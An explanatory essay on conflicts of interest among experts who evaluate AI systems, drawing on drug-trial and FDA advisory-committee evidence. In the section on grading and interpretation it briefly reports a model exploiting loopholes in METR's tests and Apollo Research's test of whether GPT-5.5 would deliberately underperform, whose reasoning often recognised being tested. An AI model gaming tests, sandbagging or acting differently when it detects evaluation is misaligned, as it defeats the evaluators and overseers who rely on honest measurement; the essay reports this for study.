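# Conflicts of interest among domain experts who evaluate AI systems

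## What a conflict of interest is and how experts come to evaluate AI

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a secondary interest, such as money, could unduly influence a professional judgment, whether or not it does. Such conflicts have long been a concern in medicine, where drug and device makers pay many of the physicians who study their products. They now matter in AI too, because AI companies, hospitals and governments rely on domain experts (specialists in fields other than AI) to find out what an AI system can do and where it fails. For example, a virologist may test whether a chatbot gives usable advice on growing a pathogen, and a radiologist may check a program that reads scans. Some of these experts take fees from the company whose system they judge, own shares in it, or hope to work with it later.

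### Primary and secondary interests

The usual definition comes from the political philosopher Dennis Thompson, whose *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993) separated a professional's primary interest from the secondary interests that compete with it. The primary interest is the purpose of the work, such as the welfare of a patient or the soundness of a study. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. A US Institute of Medicine committee adopted this framework in 2009. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of the committee's report, defines a conflict as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgment or actions regarding a primary one. Most secondary interests are legitimate, and the committee objected to them only where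 they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision.

A hypothetical radiologist has advised a start-up that makes software for marking possible tumours on chest scans. The start-up paid her in stock options, which give her the right to buy 20,000 of its shares at $3 each. She gains $140,000 if the shares reach $10 after a successful study, and nothing if they never rise above $3. Her hospital now asks her to test the software on its patients' scans. Her primary interest is an accurate account of how well the software works, and her secondary interest is the share price. She has a conflict of interest as soon as she accepts the task, even if all her readings turn out to be correct.

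The term is therefore not an accusation. As the US Office of Research Integrity puts it in its teaching text *Conflicts of Interest*, the conflict lies in the situation, not in anyone's behaviour. If the radiologist did shade her readings to lift the share price, she would be guilty of misconduct, which is a separate matter. People in her position often reply that money would never sway them, or that others should judge the work and ignore the finances. Thompson (2009) answered both objections in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*. Outsiders can rarely establish a motive, trying to do so would intrude on private lives, and professionals do not always know their own motives. Most people affected by the work lack the knowledge to judge it, and those who have that knowledge may find an error only after it has caused harm.

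Conflicts also vary in severity, which Thompson and the Institute of Medicine committee both judge by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. The likelihood rises with the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the professional's freedom to make unchecked decisions. The harm depends on what is at stake, how many people the result will affect, and how accountable the professional is to others. A gain of $140,000 would matter to most radiologists, but a radiologist's conflict would be milder if only one hospital used her result and an independent colleague reread the scans than if a national regulator relied on her word alone.

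### Three kinds of expert work

Red teaming is the deliberate probing of an AI system for harmful or faulty behaviour, usually before release. The name comes from military war games by way of computer security, where a "red team" plays the attacker. In AI, testers typically write prompts meant to draw out responses that the developer wants the system to withhold, and try another approach when one fails. Domain experts are needed because a layperson cannot tell whether a recipe for a toxin would work. AI companies recruit many of them directly. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) traces OpenAI's use of outside testers to the launch of its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, and describes how scientists later tested the o1 models on biological protocols and laboratory safety. After a workshop on AI testing, CSET (2025), a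 technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, noted that red teaming can prove that a system has weaknesses but not that it has none. Anyone who reads a report that found no weaknesses therefore has to trust that the testers tried hard, and a tie to the developer could affect how hard they tried.

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, often using a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks. Experts write the questions, supply the correct answers or judge the responses. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes specialists testing biological scenarios they had devised on the models behind ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. They used a version that answers any request, and scored how useful the help would be to a novice and to an expert like themselves. OpenAI distinguishes this "probing" from red teaming, though CSET found that many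 people use the terms for red teaming and capability testing interchangeably. Private evaluation organisations and governments also recruit experts for this work. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes third-party evaluators, those outside the AI company, as crucial to trusted adoption.

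Clinical validation tests whether a medical AI product performs as claimed on patients or patient data. Clinicians gather scans or records, establish the right diagnosis for each, and compare it with the product's output. The maker may commission the study, or a hospital may ask its own staff to run one before buying the product. Sometimes the clinician who knows the product best is its inventor. The Institute of Medicine committee accepted that a medical centre might let a scientist who holds the patent on a discovery help design an early trial, but only in exceptional cases, where safe and correct use could depend on that person's knowledge.

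Specialists without ties can be hard to find, because the knowledge that qualifies people to judge a product also makes them useful to its maker. According to *Subtle hand of interest*, in The Independent, the *New England Journal of Medicine* could find almost nobody to write editorials on dermatology when it refused articles by authors with financial conflicts, because every possible author had research money, a consultancy or shares from a drug company. AI has a similar shortage. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, many experts on the most advanced systems hold equity in the companies that build them, and excluding them all could leave too few auditors. Former employees of private companies cannot easily sell their shares at short notice. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for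 Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe a small pool of evaluators that overlaps heavily with company staff and contractors.

Both papers are mainly about people with inside knowledge of AI systems. The shortage may not extend to virologists or radiologists in general, many of whom have never dealt with an AI company, although each round of company recruitment reduces their number.

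### The ties an evaluator can have

The simplest financial tie is a fee for the evaluation. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment or free use of its models, which some decline, and states that no payment depends on the results. That condition removes the direct incentive to report good results, but an evaluator may still suspect that a harsh report will lose them the next contract. Kalkar and colleagues point to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid for the ratings of their own securities, and a bank that did not get the top grade from one agency could go to another. Fees can also encourage evaluators to overstate problems. An evaluator who earns more for each flaw has a reason to count trivial ones, and Kalkar and colleagues would forbid both extra pay for extra failures and pay for a good result.

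Consulting binds the expert to the company more closely, because it lasts longer and the expert may end up testing a product they helped to shape. Equity has a more direct effect, since the evaluation can change the share price. The Institute of Medicine committee singled out shares in small biotechnology companies, whose value may depend on one trial, and the radiologist's options are of this type. Shares in a competitor would give her the opposite incentive. A research grant from the company usually goes to a laboratory rather than to the expert personally, which the committee considered less worrying, but the salaries of junior colleagues may depend on its renewal.

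Both past employment and the hope of a future job can create a conflict of interest. An evaluator who used to work for the company may still have friends there, feel loyal to it, own its shares or hold a grudge against it. One who hopes to work there has a reason not to offend the company. Either evaluator may receive no money from it during the evaluation, so a question about current payments would not reveal the tie.

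Future access to models is a tie with no close equivalent in the older medical rules. AI developers decide who may study their systems and in what form, and researchers who probe too hard risk losing that access or facing legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Ahmad and colleagues list "picking early winners" among the risks of red teaming, because testers who see a model before its release may gain a head start in their own research or business. The Institute of Medicine committee had defended medicine's focus on money partly on the ground that companies exert influence mainly through financial relationships and cannot hand out scientific prizes. But an AI company can offer access to an unreleased model, which a scientist who needs it for their next paper may value more than a fee.

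The evaluator's funder may also have a stake in the results. A foundation or investor that pays for a benchmark might own shares in one of the companies tested, or might campaign for stricter AI laws, and the expert who writes the questions may not know. An expert could come to feel that alarming findings will help win the next grant if the funder's mission is to prevent catastrophes, or that reassuring findings will if the funder has invested in the industry.

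Some interests involve no money. An expert who has publicly warned that AI will help terrorists build weapons, or has mocked such warnings, loses face if the tests suggest otherwise. Kalkar and colleagues add that evaluators and company staff often move in the same social circles and share ideas about which risks matter, so everyone may miss some dangers. People disagree about whether any of this counts as a conflict of interest. The legal scholar Marc Rodwin, in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* (2018), defends a narrower concept from the law, under which a conflict requires an obligation to serve a party or perform a role, plus an incentive or divided loyalty that encourages the person to breach it. If intellectual commitments count too, he argues, every source of bias becomes a conflict, and efforts to control the financial ones lose their focus. He has a point about beliefs, since every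 competent specialist holds some and can't sell them off like shares. His definition can still cover the hope of a job or of continued access, since both are incentives in the ordinary sense.

The result a company would prefer is not always obvious. A high score on a hard biology test may impress investors but worry regulators, so the same tie to the company could lead an expert to play the result up or down, depending on what the company needs at the time.

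### Where a tie can act

A tie can influence an evaluation at five points: the choice of question, the design of the test, the grading, the interpretation of the results and the decision to publish. This influence is usually unintentional. According to the Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest*, unintentional bias may be a more serious threat than deliberate misconduct, because biased researchers do not notice that their behaviour has changed.

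The radiologist might ask whether the software finds large tumours as reliably as her colleagues do, but not how often it sends healthy people for a biopsy. In red teaming, the company tends to choose what gets tested. Ahmad and colleagues explain that OpenAI's internal teams generally set the first priorities, because they know the model and have seen the early results, and outside experts then refine or add to them. So even an expert with no ties to the company can end up giving an honest answer to a question chosen by someone with a stake in the result.

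Next she decides which patients to include. Leaving out blurred scans and scarred lungs would raise the software's score, and she could defend each exclusion on technical grounds. The Institute of Medicine committee wrote that a trial's lead investigator makes innumerable, often hidden decisions, including on eligibility, end points and statistics. People who test AI have similar discretion. In a test of hacking skills by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, performance improved by up to 59% when the models could process ten times as much text, OpenAI reported in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Scores were still rising at the largest amount tested. An evaluator who wanted a reassuring result could stop at a smaller amount and report a lower score that was still accurate.

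Grading requires judgment when the right answer is unclear. If software marks a faint shadow on a scan, a radiologist must decide whether it is a tumour, and her decision counts for or against the product. Such decisions can change a result substantially. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they would take a human. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours, but this fell to about 6 after human reviewers disqualified the successes that the model had achieved by exploiting loopholes in the tests.

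Suppose the software finds 88 of 100 tumours and her colleagues find 92. She can accurately write either that the two performed comparably or that the software missed 50% more tumours than the doctors did. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research faced a similar choice when it tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if high scores might block its release. The model answered correctly, which is reassuring, but in 52% of the samples its written reasoning showed signs that it had recognised a test. OpenAI's playbook reports both findings. An evaluator with a reason to please or to alarm could emphasise one and play down the other.

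If the results disappoint, the radiologist may put off writing them up, and few people outside the hospital will know that the study took place. Evaluators of unreleased AI models may not control whether their results are published. OpenAI has its outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and it reviews and approves what they publish to ensure, in its words, "both confidentiality and factual accuracy", so even a reviewer with no wish to please the company needs its consent. When evaluators work inside a developer's offices, too much company control over their notes and records could also undermine the independence of the assessment, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

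The two kinds of remedy are disclosure and structural safeguards. Disclosure tells readers or decision makers about a tie but leaves it in place. If the radiologist lists her options at the end of the published study, for example, readers still have to work out how much the options mattered. A structural safeguard removes the tie or limits its effect. The radiologist could give up the options beforehand, or a colleague who has none could grade the scans without knowing what the software marked.

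## Drug trials: what financial ties do to research results

Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products, and most trial reports name the funder. Researchers can therefore sort trials by who paid and count how many favour the product. They have published hundreds of such comparisons since the mid-1990s, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, and reviews have repeatedly found that products do better in company-funded trials. The reason is harder to establish because nobody assigns funding to trials at random.

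### When the company pays for the trial

Andreas Lundh and four colleagues pooled 75 of these papers, covering more than 8,000 drug and device trials, in Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017). Cochrane is an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. Studies sponsored by the product's maker were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to have favourable results on whether the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to have favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 other studies had favourable results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The team rated the evidence on results as moderate-quality and the evidence on conclusions as low-quality. Only four papers compared side effects, too few to show whether sponsored studies differed from others.

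Lundh and colleagues detected no difference between sponsored and other studies in how well they randomised patients, hid upcoming treatment assignments from staff, kept track of patients or reported all their outcomes. The sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or staff from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often than those of the other studies did (risk ratio 0.83). The Cochrane team concluded that sponsorship brings a bias that the standard quality checks miss.

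### When the investigator has a personal tie

A virologist whom an AI company pays to test a chatbot has a personal tie to the company, but someone else may have designed the test. This differs from a drug company funding its own trial. In medicine, personal ties and company funding often occur together, since companies tend to fund trials led by people they already pay. *The ties that bind* (Lundh and Bero, 2017) gives this overlap as one reason why earlier studies of trial authors' ties reached conflicting results.

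Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues (2017), in *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*, tried to separate the two. They took a random sample of papers published in major clinical journals in 2013 and selected 195 trials that tested whether a particular drug worked. They looked for ties between the drug's maker and the first and last authors, who usually make the main decisions. They counted consulting and speaking fees, travel, employment, shares and patents, but not research grants, because those go to institutions. They also searched the authors' other papers, the web, a payments database and patent records, and found ties for 34 authors who had not declared any in the trial report.

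Of the 132 trials with an author who had financial ties, 103 (78%) had a positive result, meaning that the drug met its main goal. Of the 63 trials without such an author, 33 (52%) had one. The odds of a positive result were 103 to 29 with ties and 33 to 30 without, an odds ratio of 3.23. The ratio was 3.57 (1.7 to 7.7) after the team adjusted for industry funding, and 3.37 (1.4 to 7.9) after they also adjusted for the trial's size, phase, specialty, comparator and other features. Because positive results were common, the odds ratio makes the gap look larger than it is. In the raw figures, trials with a tied author were about one and a half times as likely to be positive.

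Industry funding was not associated with favourable results in the adjusted analysis. Applied Clinical Trials' *Investigators financial ties come under close scrutiny* reports that Lundh found this unexpected and complicated to interpret. One difficulty is that few trials in the sample could separate the effect of funding from that of personal ties. By the team's percentages, only about 20 industry-funded trials had no tied author, and about 20 trials with other funding had one. When Ahn and colleagues analysed only the trials without industry funding, favourable results were again more likely if authors had declared ties, but the confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 15, so chance could explain the difference.

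The British drug industry's trade association raised a different objection. In *Financial ties between researchers and the pharmaceutical industry*, published in The Pharmaceutical Journal, its head of medical affairs pointed out that 43% of the investigators worked in the United States, whereas money for British trials goes to hospitals and universities. But the team had not counted institutional money as a tie, and adjusting for the first author's country barely changed the result.

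Authors may also leave ties out of their papers. In a 2019 study in the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*, researchers compared the declarations in about 590 papers on medical products with Open Payments, the US government database of payments from drug and device makers to clinicians and teaching hospitals. The two did not match for 69% of the papers. In 58%, the authors had omitted ties that companies had reported, and in 11%, they had declared ties that were missing from the database. Three clinicians then rated how favourable each paper was to the product, without knowing who had written it or who had paid the authors. Their ratings were favourable 73% of the time when the authors' declarations were incomplete, and 62% of the time when the authors had no ties.

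The figure for papers with any tie, declared or not, was 74%, so the omissions may matter little. Neither the amount of money nor the tie's relevance to the product was significantly related to the ratings, which is hard to reconcile with a simple exchange of payment for praise. Companies may instead prefer researchers who are enthusiastic about new products, or those who work on promising ones.

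### How a sound-looking trial can favour its sponsor

A company can influence a trial's result while following sound methods, such as by comparing its drug with a weak rival or choosing patients who suit its purpose. An earlier unsponsored review had found that St John's wort, a herbal remedy, was effective for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, funded a trial of the herb, and the investigators concluded that it did not work for major depression. Critics replied that the patients were seriously depressed, and that even the herb's advocates did not expect it to help such people. Both conclusions may be correct, but the trial's conclusion is more useful to a company that sells a competing drug.

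Investigators can also bias results by choosing which outcomes to report. By the usual standard, a drug with no effect has a 5% chance of showing a statistically significant difference on any one measure. With 20 independent measures, the chance of at least one such difference is 64%. If the investigators report only that measure, the drug will look effective.

Investigators can also report every number correctly and still mislead through favourable wording, which researchers call spin. For example, the report of a trial that narrowly fails on its main outcome might still call the drug "promising and well tolerated". The mismatch between results and conclusions that the Cochrane review found is one sign of spin. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guideline for authors, cites an older analysis of randomised trials. In that analysis, the odds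 that a trial's authors recommended the experimental drug as the treatment of choice were 5.3 times higher when a for-profit organisation had funded the trial, even after adjustment for the size of the drug's effect.

Finally, a company may leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Checking the quality of published papers can't reveal this, because each paper may accurately report its own trial.

Study 329, a randomised trial of the antidepressant Paxil, combined selective outcomes with spin. The 2001 paper on the trial reported that Paxil was safe and effective for patients aged 12 to 18. Independent researchers reanalysed the data in 2015 and found that the drug had done no better than a placebo on any of the outcomes chosen in advance, so the claim of effectiveness had rested on other measures. They also found a "clinically significant" increase in suicidal thoughts and actions, according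 to Gizmodo's *Judge kills lawsuit against infamous study that might have increased teen suicides*.

The consequences took decades, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). In 2012 the drug's maker, GlaxoSmithKline, paid $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, including that it had unlawfully promoted Paxil for adolescents. Prosecutors also alleged that the company had helped prepare and distribute a misleading journal article. The journal attached no warning to the paper until September 2025, shortly after a lawyer sued the journal's owner and publisher. By then other papers had cited the study 451 times. A judge has since dismissed the suit, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*. Critics singled out Study 329 because it was so bad, so it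 does not show how common such cases are.

### Whether the money is the cause

Companies have good reason to fund trials of drugs they expect to succeed. They may also hire the most capable investigators. Either practice could produce the pattern in the Cochrane review even if money never influenced anyone's judgment.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, controlled for the choice of drug by comparing trials of the same drugs with different funders. In the 1990s and 2000s, for example, Wyeth funded 14 trials that compared its antidepressant Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor was more effective in 12 of those trials but in only one of the three with other funding, although all 17 were double-blind and used the same standard outcomes.

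The method also works for drugs tested against a placebo. In published trials where the maker of paroxetine (Paxil) was involved, 47% of patients on the drug responded, compared with 31% on the placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In trials without the maker, the figures were 25% and 23%, an advantage of 2 points. The difference between the two advantages, 14 points, is an estimate of how much sponsorship adds to the drug's measured advantage. Subtracting the placebo response first matters because patients in one set of trials might have been more likely to recover with or without the drug.

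Oostrom extended this comparison to 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. A drug's average advantage over the placebo, or over the least effective treatment in trials without one, was 0.35 standard deviations. The maker's involvement added 0.17, or 49% of that average. Oostrom also confirmed part of the objection by finding that companies fund more effective drugs and choose weaker rivals to test them against. Comparisons that ignore which drugs were in the trial therefore mix these choices with the effect of sponsorship, but the choice of drugs cannot explain a gap between trials of the same pair of treatments.

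The gap was even larger, at 83% of the average advantage, when Oostrom compared only industry-funded trials, in which the companies often had opposing interests. An older review of 542 psychiatry studies found a similar pattern. Graham, Karnes and colleagues report in *Evidence for stratified conflicts of interest policies in research contexts* that results were positive in 78% of the studies funded by the drug's maker, 48% of those with no drug company funding, and 28% of those funded by a competitor.

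Most of the gap seems to arise after the trials have ended. Oostrom identified 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, and had results for only 23% of them. Among those with known results, good results made publication more likely, and much more so when the drug's maker was involved. When Oostrom filled in the missing trials by assuming they resembled the known unpublished ones, the sponsorship effect shrank by 50% to 90%, depending on how many were missing. These estimates have large errors. Observable features of trial design and patients explained only about 4% of the effect, though the margin of error reaches 45%. The effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading journals began to require trial registration.

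If non-publication is the main cause of the bias, much of it comes from the company's control over what gets published, and the investigators may have done honest work. This matters for AI evaluation because a company such as OpenAI can review and approve what its outside assessors publish.

Other researchers who compared similar trials have found much weaker effects. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, combined eight studies that covered 2,725 trials. These studies compared commercially funded trials with other trials in the same meta-analysis, a statistical summary of trials on one question, which reduces the risk that differences between treatments distort the result (Nejstgaard, Lundh and colleagues, *Combining meta-epidemiological study datasets on commercial funding of randomised clinical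 trials*). Overall, commercially funded trials did not show significantly larger benefits. The ratio was 0.95 (0.85 to 1.06), where a figure below 1 means that commercially funded trials exaggerate the benefit. But in the studies that examined how likely the funder was to have influenced the trial, trials at high risk of such influence exaggerated the benefit by 12% on average.

Some specialties may have no detectable problem. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of 178 hand surgery trials, found no relationship between conflicts of interest and results that favoured the funder. Because this contradicted earlier findings, the team called for confirmation.

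These findings conflict with the Cochrane review less than they seem to, because Lundh and colleagues pooled favourable verdicts, whereas Nejstgaard and colleagues compared the size of the benefit. A large trial can detect a small benefit that a small trial would miss, so a company that pays for more patients may get more favourable verdicts without exaggerating the benefit. Comparing trials within a meta-analysis also removes much of the advantage a company gains by testing its drug against a weak rival. The remaining exaggeration is modest and appears in trials that the funder was likely to have influenced, so control over a study may matter more than funding.

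Neither approach deals with the choice of investigator. Oostrom compared drugs, and only 7% of the treatments in that dataset counted as sponsored solely because of the authors' declared interests. The Cochrane review gives little support to the idea that companies hire people who run better trials, since sponsored trials were better only at blinding. Poor blinding tends to inflate a drug's apparent benefit, because patients and doctors expect the new treatment to work, so better blinding should have made favourable results rarer.

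It is more plausible that companies hire investigators who already believe in their drugs. Such an investigator may accept a consultancy from a drug's maker and also write an optimistic paper, but would have written the same paper without the money. The trial's result may also have led to the financial tie. Ahn and colleagues searched for ties in the two years before publication, when the investigators may already have known the result, and a company might well pay someone to give talks about a trial that went well. Salomeh Keyhani, the senior author, accepted that the study could not prove cause and effect, but told Wood, in *Conflicting Results*, that it would be naive to think that financial ties have no impact on an investigator.

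### What the studies leave open about individual experts

Medical researchers have studied the companies that fund research much more than the people those companies pay. Graham and colleagues examined the design of 167 studies published between 1986 and 2021, including the 75 in the Cochrane review. All but three measured the effect of industry sponsorship, but only 33 measured authors' ties separately. Another 35 counted an author's job or other tie as a form of industry funding, so readers cannot tell from their results which of the two mattered.

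None of the 167 studies examined whether the size of an author's tie was related to the results. Universities and medical associations nevertheless set thresholds for disclosure, such as $5,000 for researchers with US federal health funding. The 2019 comparison with Open Payments did group payments by size and found no significant relationship, but one null result cannot establish that small and large payments are equally harmful. Graham and colleagues recommend strict rules for all ties until someone shows that particular kinds carry less risk.

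They found the most consistent pattern for authors employed by the company, and more recent figures fit it. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 91.5% of industry-sponsored trials with at least one industry author favoured the sponsor, against 78.8% of those without one. The researchers cautioned that their results do not necessarily prove bias, according to Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials*. Employees are also a poor model for a radiologist or virologist who is paid for a few days of testing. That tie is closer to a consultancy, which Ahn and colleagues counted together with jobs, shares and patents.

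To isolate the effect of a fee, researchers would have to assign it at random, or have experts with and without financial ties judge the same material without knowing whose product it was. Neither was possible in the 167 studies, because they all analysed trials that had already taken place.

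## FDA advisory committees: how experts with ties vote

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs and medical devices may be sold, often asks committees of outside specialists for advice. Members with and without ties to a product's maker hear the same evidence on the same day and vote in public. They usually had no part in designing the trials and cannot withhold the results, so their votes isolate individual judgment better than trial reports do. These committees are the closest medical counterpart to the specialists who judge AI systems.

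### How the FDA recruits and screens its advisers

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the FDA staffs its advisory committees in *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026). The FDA has more than 30 committees. It generally invites nominations in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and appoints most members for up to four years. It can add temporary members who know the topic of a particular meeting. Most standing members become "special government employees", who work for the government for at most 130 days a year, usually for pay. The two committees that review opioid painkillers each have 11 core voting members, one of whom represents consumers. An industry representative may also take part but cannot vote and is not subject to the conflict rules.

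The FDA makes the final decision but usually follows its advisory committees' advice. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 meetings held from 2010 to 2021 and found that 88% of the agency's actions matched the committees' votes.

Federal law generally bars committee members from a meeting that could affect their own finances or those of a spouse or child. Before each meeting, members fill in a confidential form about shares, consulting, grants and other links to the topic. If FDA staff find a conflict, they can exclude the member from the meeting or seek a waiver. The law allows a waiver if the interest is so small that it is unlikely to affect the member's work, or if the need for the member's expertise outweighs the potential conflict. At least 15 days before the meeting, the FDA must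 publish the type and size of the interest and its reasons for the waiver.

In January 2025, for instance, a committee considered an injection for leg pain caused by a damaged spinal disc. One member owned shares worth between $25,000 and $50,000 in two competing companies. The FDA granted a waiver because it considered the member's expertise necessary and because the shares made up less than 5% of the member's investments, not counting property. Such waivers are now uncommon. Across 17 drug committees, GAO counted 2,566 invitations to meetings between June 2018 and September 2024, which led to 123 recusals and 51 waivers. The cancer drug committee received 24 of the waivers.

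Some ties, such as a close relationship with someone at the company, fall short of a legal conflict but could make a reasonable person doubt a member's impartiality. The FDA can authorise members with such ties to take part, and it does not publish the authorisations. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers one tie of this type. At 38% of the voting meetings held between 2013 and 2022, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11% of meetings, the group's funders included the company whose drug was under review. Many of these affiliations were not mentioned at the meetings.

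Outsiders cannot check how the FDA decides which financial interests count. It withdrew its ten-step guidance in 2019 and had not replaced it by March 2026, according to GAO. The agency also consults its committees less often. They reviewed about half of new drugs in 2010 and 6% in 2021, according to AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*. A colleague of Daval's said in Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025) that the FDA cancelled nearly all its committee meetings in 2025 and held ad hoc panels instead, with apparent intellectual conflicts among the panellists. FDA officials told GAO that the federal law on advisory committees does not cover these panels.

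### How members with ties vote

The largest study of voting is Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014). It covers 1,379 members of drug committees, who cast 15,739 votes on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. About half of the meetings had at least one member with a financial conflict, according to Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016).

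Members with ties only to the sponsor, the company seeking approval, were more likely to vote in its favour than members without ties (odds ratio 1.49, p = 0.03). If half of the members without ties vote for a drug, this ratio means about 60% of members tied only to the sponsor do. For members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone, the odds ratio was 4.97, which would raise the share from 50% to about 83%. That estimate is imprecise, since its p-value of 0.005 implies a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 15. Members who owned part of the sponsor or gave paid talks for it alone were also more likely to vote in its favour.

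Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors voted much like members with none (odds ratio 1.16, p = 0.48). One explanation is that someone who works for rival companies gains little from any one company's success. Another is that companies recruit advisers who already favour their products, as they may do with trial investigators. The voting records are not enough to distinguish these explanations. It is also uncertain whether members with mixed ties vote differently from members tied only to the sponsor, because the p-value for mixed ties implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 1.8, which includes the sponsor-only odds ratio of 1.49.

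*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie, Almeida and colleagues, 2006), an earlier study for the consumer group Public Citizen, found a weaker pattern in drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. Members with any conflict were 1.1 times as likely as others to vote for the drug, for example 55% instead of 50%. The team wrote that nobody would tolerate such a bias in a jury, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2006). But excluding everyone with a conflict would not have reversed the outcome at any meeting they studied. Lurie, who later worked at the FDA, called the relationship "small" in testimony published by CSPI (2024), the consumer group he now leads. The pattern may be weaker than Pham-Kanter's partly because the study counted all conflicts together, and ties to competitors could dilute the effect of ties to the sponsor.

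Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, found little significant evidence that committee members voted in their financial interests, and stronger evidence that expertise and links to advocacy groups influenced votes.

A modest effect on each member's vote can produce a larger effect on the committee's decision. Suppose eleven members vote independently and a drug needs six votes. If each member has a 50% chance of voting for it, roughly the rate for members without ties, the chance of a majority is also 50%. If all eleven have ties only to the sponsor and each has a 60% chance of voting for the drug, the chance of a majority rises to 75%.

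This example exaggerates what usually happens. Typically only about 13% of a committee's members had a conflict of any type, which is one or two people out of eleven. If one member has a 60% chance of voting for approval and the other ten have a 50% chance, the chance of a majority for approval is 52%. With two members at 60%, it is 55%. The calculation also assumes that the ties cause the difference in votes and that the drug is a close call for everyone. Real members listen to one another and respond to the same evidence, so they tend to vote alike. If all eleven always voted the same way, the chance of approval would rise only from 50% to 60%.

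### Payments after the vote

The FDA's form asks about current interests, contracts under negotiation and recent speaking or writing work, so members cannot use it to declare payments that companies have not yet offered. In a 2018 investigation for the journal Science, the reporter Charles Piller looked for later payments to 107 physicians who had voted on 28 drugs that the FDA approved. Over almost four years, 40 of them received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the makers of those drugs or from competitors, including seven who received more than $1 million.

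The cardiologist Jonathan Halperin sat on the FDA advisory committee that voted seven to one in 2010 to approve AstraZeneca's blood thinner Brilinta. Between 2013 and 2016, AstraZeneca and its competitors paid or reimbursed him more than $200,000 for accommodation, fees and consulting. AstraZeneca also declared nearly $2 million in research payments linked to him. Halperin said this money went to Duke University for a trial whose data monitoring committee he chaired, and that the prospect of payment had not influenced his advice. But he agreed that expecting future rewards can cause bias.

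The totals do not establish that anyone sold a vote. Leading specialists attract company money whether or not they advise the FDA, and much of the sum was research funding. A better test would compare payments to members who voted for a drug with payments to those who voted against it. Still, a member can guess which vote a future client would prefer without anyone making an offer. FDA staff may face the same temptation. Piller found that of 16 medical examiners who had worked on the 28 approvals and then left for new jobs, 11 worked or consulted for companies they had recently regulated. An AI evaluator who hopes for a job at the company under test is in a similar position.

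Piller also found ties that existing rules should have caught. Of the 17 physicians who received the most money afterwards, 11 had acknowledged support from competitors in journal articles published near the time of their FDA service, and five of those 11 had also acknowledged support from the maker of a drug they reviewed. The FDA had not publicly noted any of these ties or issued any waivers. The physicians may have failed to report the ties, or the FDA may have known about them and judged them harmless. Piller could not find out which, because the agency said it could not locate some of the forms and refused to release another. FDA officials told GAO that they rely on what members declare and do not check other sources, which they consider unreliable or not directly relevant.

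### What strict exclusion would cost

Halperin told Science that an experienced adviser was probably better than "a bunch of unconflicted high school students". David Kessler, a former FDA head, said the agency has to be flexible when so many specialists take industry money.

The cap that Congress placed on the number of waivers from 2007 to 2012 tested this argument. Golec and Cooper (2015) report in *FDA Advisory Committees* that the head of the FDA's drug centre said the restrictions made vacancies hard to fill. Cooper and Golec (2019) found that members' average expertise fell sharply after the cap was introduced and that votes for approval became more common. If the cap caused both changes, it made the committees less knowledgeable and more favourable to drug companies. But the drugs under review may also have changed over those years, which a before-and-after comparison cannot easily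 rule out.

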